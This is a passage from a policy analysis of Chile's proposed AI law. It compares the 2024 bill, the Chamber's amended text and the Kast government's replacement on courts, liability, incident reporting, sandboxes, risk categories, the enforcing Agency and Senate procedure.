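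The Corte Suprema, as the Supreme Court is called in Spanish, found this procedure mostly consistent with the model it recommends for disputes with public bodies. Chile already has about 100 such procedures, each with its own rules on courts and appeals. The justices would prefer specialised administrative courts or, until Congress creates them, a common procedure. They made three main criticisms of article 27:

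- The claimant would have to go to the Court of Appeals where it is domiciled. The justices prefer a choice between the place where the authority took the decision, the place where it had its effects and the place where the property in question is.
- The court could reject a badly drafted claim outright. They recommended giving claimants a chance to correct mistakes.
- The article does not specify what kind of appeal the Supreme Court would hear. The justices favour cassation, which examines errors of law and procedure, over a full second instance.

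The domicile rule would cause particular trouble for foreign firms. The Madrid company, for example, has no domicile in Chile and so no local Court of Appeals. The Supreme Court's alternative would solve this, because the Agency would have made its decision in Chile.

### Claims for compensation

Article 28 of the 2024 text would let anyone harmed by the use of an AI system sue the operator for compensation, which a fine would not provide. The court could order the operator to stop the harmful activity, pay damages and take steps to prevent the breach from continuing. It could also make the operator pay to publish the judgment in a newspaper of the claimant's choice. Under article 29, these cases would follow Chile's summary procedure, a faster form of civil trial.

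Boric's government described article 28 in its message as liability for fault, although the article does not mention fault. If that reading is right, the applicant would have to prove that a firm's carelessness caused her loss. Most of the evidence would be in the provider's model, test results and logs. The bill gives claimants no special right to see these and does not shift the burden of proof to the operator. It also does not divide liability between the provider and the deployer, so the applicant might sue both and each might blame the other.

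Amunátegui and colleagues think that special liability rules for AI would do more harm than good. They want claimants to prove fault and causation under ordinary civil law, and would allow presumptions of fault only as an exception in rules for particular sectors. They argue that broad liability without fault would keep companies out of the market, which is a reasonable worry for a small country that imports much of its technology. But someone who cannot inspect a model will rarely be able to prove that its developer was careless, so requiring proof of fault would leave many victims without compensation.

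The Supreme Court supported the summary procedure because it is quicker. It was less satisfied with the wording of article 28, which allows the judgment to be published when the judgment expressly orders it. The justices pointed out that any court order has to appear in the judgment.

### Serious incidents

Article 13 would let anyone report a serious incident to the Agency but would not require anyone to do so, including the operator. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Agency would inform the operator of any report it received so that the operator could warn the people affected and deal with the fault. The operator would have to give this warning as soon as it found a probable link between the system and the incident, and within 72 hours of learning of the incident.

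A hospital that discovered its diagnostic software had missed tumours in a group of patients would have three days to tell them, but would not have to tell the Agency. If it told nobody, it could be sued but apparently not fined, because of the gap in article 24.

The definition of a serious incident is also very broad. Besides deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, it covers any damage to another person or their property, and any fault that could cause such damage. A delivery robot scratching a parked car would count as a serious incident. The Agency could receive many trivial reports from the public but none from operators about the worst failures.

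### Testing without fines

The 2024 text would allow any state body to set up a sandbox, a supervised space in which companies test new AI systems for a limited time before launch. The health ministry, for example, could agree a plan with a start-up to test software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The ministry would guide and supervise the test, and the start-up would have to reduce any significant risk as soon as it appeared. If the start-up failed to do so, the ministry could suspend or end the test.

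Under article 21, a company that kept to the plan and followed the authority's guidance in good faith would be exempt from the bill's fines, but it would still have to pay for any harm to third parties. Article 21 does not seem to require fault, whereas the government describes article 28 as requiring it. A patient harmed in the test might therefore find it easier to win damages than a patient harmed by the finished product.

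The exemption covers only "potential providers", so a public hospital that used the software on its patients during the test could still face a fine as a deployer, which might discourage hospitals from joining. The start-up would be exempt from every fine in article 25, including those for banned systems. The bill doesn't clearly prevent a state body from approving a test of a banned system, and the Agency could neither veto the plan nor fine the company that ran the test.

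Small firms would have priority access to sandboxes, as far as budgets allowed.

### Whether the Agency would be ready

The Agency has not yet started work. Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the government asked Congress for another year so that companies and public bodies could prepare and the Agency could issue its rules. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that the Senate's constitution committee unanimously approved the idea on 20 October, when the proposed date was still December 2027. In November, Congress agreed to a shorter delay, until 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026).

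The government expects the Agency to explain before that date how it will apply the data protection law. The delay bill therefore provides for the Agency's board to be appointed early, El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports. An opinion column published two days later, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the authorities use them to appoint the board, set up the Agency and publish its guidance on time.

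Appointing the board may be difficult. The government proposed to enlarge it from three members to five. The President would choose them with the agreement of two thirds of the senators in office, which means 34 votes if all 50 seats are filled. Kast's economic reform won only 26 votes in June, so the government would need considerable support from the opposition.

Amunátegui and colleagues report complaints that the bill gives the Agency broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. Under the 2024 text, the Ministry of Science would pay for the law's first year from its own budget, with extra money from the Treasury if the Finance Ministry agreed. The text sets no amount aside for the Agency. If Congress passed the AI law in 2027 with the 2024 text's starting date, the Agency would have to begin enforcing the bans in January 2028, less than three months after it began enforcing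 the data protection law.

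## The dispute over regulating by risk, and the government's replacement text

### The case for the original design

Boric's government wanted the law to prevent harm from AI before it occurred. According to Amunátegui and colleagues' summary of its message to Congress, the government expected AI to widen access to education and help with health, farming and climate change, but thought these gains depended on regulating the risks properly. Some victims can do little once they have been harmed. A job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that software was involved, and a court cannot easily undo the copying of a million faces into a database.

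The four categories would keep the burden in proportion, since most systems would have almost no duties. Radio Nuevo Mundo reports that the government also pointed to the bill's sandboxes and its measures for smaller firms as evidence that it had balanced protection with innovation. Companies would also get some certainty, because each category would have its own rules, as Etcheverry told Semanario Local. But they might wait a year for the ministry's list. Etcheverry's July 2024 slides, published by ICARE, include an estimate by the research firm IDC that 56% of AI projects in Spanish-speaking America take six months or less, so many companies could start and finish a project before they knew its category.

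The Ministry of Science also wanted Chile to align with international standards. In her slides, Etcheverry listed the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's rules for recommendation algorithms. The argument for alignment has weakened because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the European Commission has proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Alignment would still help Chilean companies that sell in Europe, since they have to follow the European rules anyway, but companies that sell only in Chile would gain little from it.

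Musicians had a separate dispute with Boric's government over copyright. The authors' society SCD wants AI developers to get permission before they use protected works. According to its statement in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual* (2026), the exception in article 31 of the 2024 text was replaced by a narrower one for research and non-profit purposes, then dropped from the bill after the committee unanimously rejected it. SCD is also arguing for protection in advance, but its argument is about consent and does not depend on sorting systems by risk.

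### One law for a general technology

Amunátegui and colleagues, who teach law and mathematics at the Catholic University, make the fullest case against the design. In their December 2025 study, they accept that the bill's intentions are good but object that Congress is trying to regulate a general-purpose technology with a single statute, which they compare to passing a "framework law" on electricity or mathematics. They give the example of a chatbot, which raises questions of consumer law when it deals with customers and of medical liability when it assists in surgery.

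That example is a better argument for the bill than against it, because under the 2024 text the same chatbot would probably be limited-risk on a customer service line and high-risk in an operating theatre. The comparison with electricity is also weaker than it sounds, because Chile has a general electricity law, although it regulates the power industry and not everything people do with electricity.

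The objection about overlapping rules is harder to answer. A bank's credit model would have to comply with both the AI law and the banking regulator's rules, and the two supervisors could disagree. The 2024 text would let the bank reuse its existing risk procedure, but seems to make no similar allowance for the other six duties.

The study also notes that the Senate's committee on the future concluded in 2023 that Chile was not ready for a framework law and should first find out where existing laws no longer fit. Etcheverry had presented the Senate's expert consultations as a source for the government's bill, so she seems to have treated them as support for a kind of law the committee thought premature. Other critics wanted Chile to get its data protection and cybersecurity laws working first. That advice looks sounder now than it did in 2024, because the Agency has still not opened.

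### Models without a fixed use

Amunátegui and colleagues argue that nobody can classify a general-purpose model by its use, because it has no single use. The 2024 text partly addresses this, since if a hospital adapts such a model to sort emergency patients, the hospital's system has a clear purpose and the ministry can put it on the list. But the hospital would then have duties it could not easily meet, such as documenting a model that another company trained.

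The deputies made this problem worse by counting development and testing among the "uses" to be classified. A company training a general model would therefore have to choose a risk category before anyone had decided what the model was for, and it would probably choose the lowest.

The EU had a similar problem because the first draft of its AI Act dates from 2021, before the main chatbots were released. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The study treats this late addition as a sign of a flawed design, but Chile could equally follow the EU's example by keeping its categories for particular uses and adding a few duties for the developers of large models.

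The study also criticizes the bill for not banning tampering with training data. The 2024 text has no such ban, but it would require high-risk systems to meet cybersecurity and data governance rules, which should cover an attacker who planted false examples in the training data. Systems outside that category would be subject only to the general principles, which carry no fines.

### Standards and lawsuits instead of categories

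Amunátegui and colleagues would drop the bill's risk categories, infractions and fines. Under their proposal, Congress would instead amend the laws of particular sectors, giving priority to consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices, and existing regulators would supervise AI in their own fields. Some regulators have already started. The consumer service, Sernac, has issued a circular on AI, and the Financial Market Commission has consulted the public on rules for investment advice and algorithmic trading.

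Technical standards for building models would apply in every sector. Developers would have to keep traceable records, use suitable data and test their models in proportion to the harm they could foresee. To encourage this, the study proposes a "safe harbour" under which a developer certified to an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, would be legally presumed to have taken due care.

Suppose the Madrid company from the earlier example held that certificate. A woman marked down by its CV-ranking software would have to overcome the presumption in court and also prove that the software caused her loss. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so the company could meet it and still sell software that produces biased rankings. The paper also treats bias largely as a question of whether the training data was lawful under Chile's data protection and anti-discrimination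 laws. But a retailer's past hiring records could be lawful and still lead to a ranking that favours men.

The study itself contains a strong argument against relying on lawsuits. It says digital technologies can do small amounts of damage to large numbers of people, who generally have no standing to sue and have each lost too little for a case to be worthwhile. A regulator that can open a case on its own initiative is most useful for this kind of harm. The study is also inconsistent about liability. It rejects broad liability without fault, but later expects the courts to develop criteria for it.

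Their proposals for the state are more convincing. Public bodies would have to register the AI systems they use, obtain an audit before spending money on a new one, and keep the audit report for anyone who asked to see it. People would have a right to intelligible reasons for decisions about them. These proposals address a real gap. Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a Library of Congress report, found that the Chilean state's use of AI rests mainly on circulars, codes of ethics and recommendations. The 2024 text would bind ministries as it binds companies, but would not require ministries to register their AI systems.

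### What industry and the Transparency Council objected to

More than 35 people and organisations spoke to the Chamber's committee on the future in 2023 and 2024. Amazon told the deputies that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad. It was right, at least about the bans on social scoring and on exploiting vulnerabilities. But Congress could narrow the wording and keep the categories, as the EU's version of the same bans shows.

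ALAI, an association of internet companies in Latin America, expected the bill to overload operators with paperwork and create legal uncertainty, especially through its risk categories and its rules on civil liability. The paperwork would fall mainly on operators of high-risk systems, and article 8 of the 2024 text allows lighter standards for small firms. The objection about uncertainty is stronger, because article 28 leaves open whether claimants must prove fault, though Congress could settle that with a one-word amendment.

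The Transparency Council, the state body that oversees access to public information, found the bill's treatment of transparency and explainability insufficient, but also warned against regulating too early and needlessly restricting systems that people already use. Both criticisms can be right. The 2024 text promises an explanation of a system's result only "where appropriate", which gives an applicant for a state benefit little to rely on. It also bans inferring emotions at work, with no exception for safety equipment.

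The deputies' cuts left some excess in the bill. The Chamber text now limits incidents to harm that has occurred, but it adds environmental damage and copyright breaches to the definition, so a chatbot that reproduced a protected song would be in the same class as a medical system that killed a patient.

### Kast's replacement

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the existing bill "incongruente" (inconsistent) and criticised its reliance on a European model of prevention and prohibitions, according to T13. She looked instead to the United States and Singapore for ways to attract investment. Singapore has no law that directly regulates AI, but Amunátegui and colleagues note that it has relevant rules for finance and personal data and a framework for testing AI. Regulation is not always lighter without a framework law. China also regulates AI piece by piece, and has binding rules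 on labelling AI-generated content.

Lincolao said in October that the government wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation "at all levels", and that a country that only observes is a passenger. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reports that she called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. If it is, innovation alone is not a reason to remove the safety rules, and she would have to show that these particular rules do more harm than good. On jobs, she proposed training workers and stressed that people could also teach themselves, for example on YouTube.

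Olmos and Rivera describe the substitute text of 4 December as a framework law that would allow the development, use and adoption of AI without prior authorisation. It focuses strongly on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

The freedom to use AI without prior authorisation would change less than it appears to, because the 2024 text does not require authorisation either. It might have more effect on other laws. Medical software, for example, may need approval from health regulators, and a general right to use AI without permission could lead to a dispute over whether that approval is still needed. Congress could prevent this by stating that sectoral permit requirements still apply.

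The risk categories have probably gone. Cooperativa reported in October that the draft had none, and the government's whole argument was against them. It is less certain that the bans have gone, since a law can prohibit a practice without a scale of risks. Olmos and Rivera mention neither the bans nor the Agency in their summary. If the bans have gone too, the shopping centre that wanted to compare visitors' faces with a list of suspected shoplifters would have to comply with the data protection law, but no AI law would forbid the practice outright.

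The Agency would probably lose the AI powers that the 2024 text gives it, because it would have no AI fines to impose. It would still supervise personal data under Law 21.719, including the data in the CV-ranking tool. Sector regulators, where they exist, would oversee software that uses no personal data.

The substitute text follows the Catholic University's study in leaving penalties to other laws, concentrating on the state and apparently dropping the risk categories. But it is still a framework law, the form the study rejects. Without common technical standards or a plan to amend the sector laws, it would accept the study's criticisms but omit most of its remedies.

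Corvalán (2026), in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*, reports that experts had already warned in September that the government would need to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Gandolfi (2026), in *Ley de IA en Chile*, an opinion column published while the draft was unfinished, argues for judging each model by whether it protects people and helps Chile build its own AI capabilities, rather than treating the debate as a contest between those who want to speed AI up and those who want to restrict it. A text that only removes obstacles would do little to protect people or build those capabilities.

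### The dispute over tax breaks

Part of the delay came from inside the government. Lincolao's draft offered technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation, which would normally let a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profits at once instead of over several years. The company would pay less tax at first and more later, so the Treasury would have to wait for the money. Cooperativa reported on 4 November that the proposal had drawn objections over its effect on public finances. The draft as a whole had met resistance from Kast's advisers, the Finance Ministry and the ministry that manages the government's business in Congress.

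The objectors seem to have won for now. Olmos and Rivera report that tax incentives and the use of protected works would be left for the debate in Congress. But senators could not add the tax break themselves, because under Chile's constitution only the President can propose tax cuts.

### The three versions compared

CCS's *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025) still shows the Agency as supervisor, in coordination with the National Cybersecurity Agency. These slides date from June, after the committee on the future had approved the amended bill, which suggests that the Agency keeps this role in the Chamber text.

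| | 2024 text | Chamber text | Substitute text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Four | Four, all defined by use | Probably none |
| Harms that make a system or use high-risk | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers | Harm to fundamental rights | Probably no such category |
| Bans | Seven | Yes, in article 7 | Unclear |
| Prior authorisation | Not required | Not required, according to the ministry | Not required |
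| Supervisor of AI | The Agency | Probably the Agency | Unclear; probably existing regulators |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM | Infractions and sanctions in the bill itself | Left to sectoral and general laws |
| Copyright exception | Yes | Removed, according to SCD | Left for debate |

### If the Senate adopts the substitute

Senators may first have to decide whether they can consider the substitute text, because Chile's constitution allows amendments only if they relate directly to a bill's fundamental ideas. Hermosilla and Jara (2022), in *Las indicaciones legislativas en el proceso de formación de la ley*, describe two earlier bills, on private health insurance and the Water Code, for which the government filed complete replacements in the second chamber. In both cases, arguments about whether this was constitutional took up several sessions and temporarily halted work on the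 bill. The committee on the Water Code eventually accepted the replacement in the form of partial amendments.

Kast's government could argue that its text keeps to the original subject, because promoting AI was always one of the bill's aims. Article 1 of the Chamber text commits the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs. Opponents could reply that the bill's central idea was to regulate uses that endanger people's rights, and that a law without risk categories or penalties no longer does this.

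If the Senate passed the substitute, the bill would return to the Chamber of Deputies, which would vote on a text very different from the one it had approved. A simple majority of the deputies present could accept it. If they rejected it, a joint committee would look for a compromise. If that failed, the President could ask the Chamber to reconsider the Senate's version, and the deputies would then need two thirds of those present to defeat it outright. If a smaller majority voted against it, the text would go back to the Senate, where it would need two thirds to pass.

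Even then, if sanctions were left to a sector's law and that law had no penalty that fit a harmful use of AI, there would be no sanction until Congress amended it. Senators who wanted to close that gap by giving a regulator new powers would need Kast's support, because only the President can propose new functions for public bodies.
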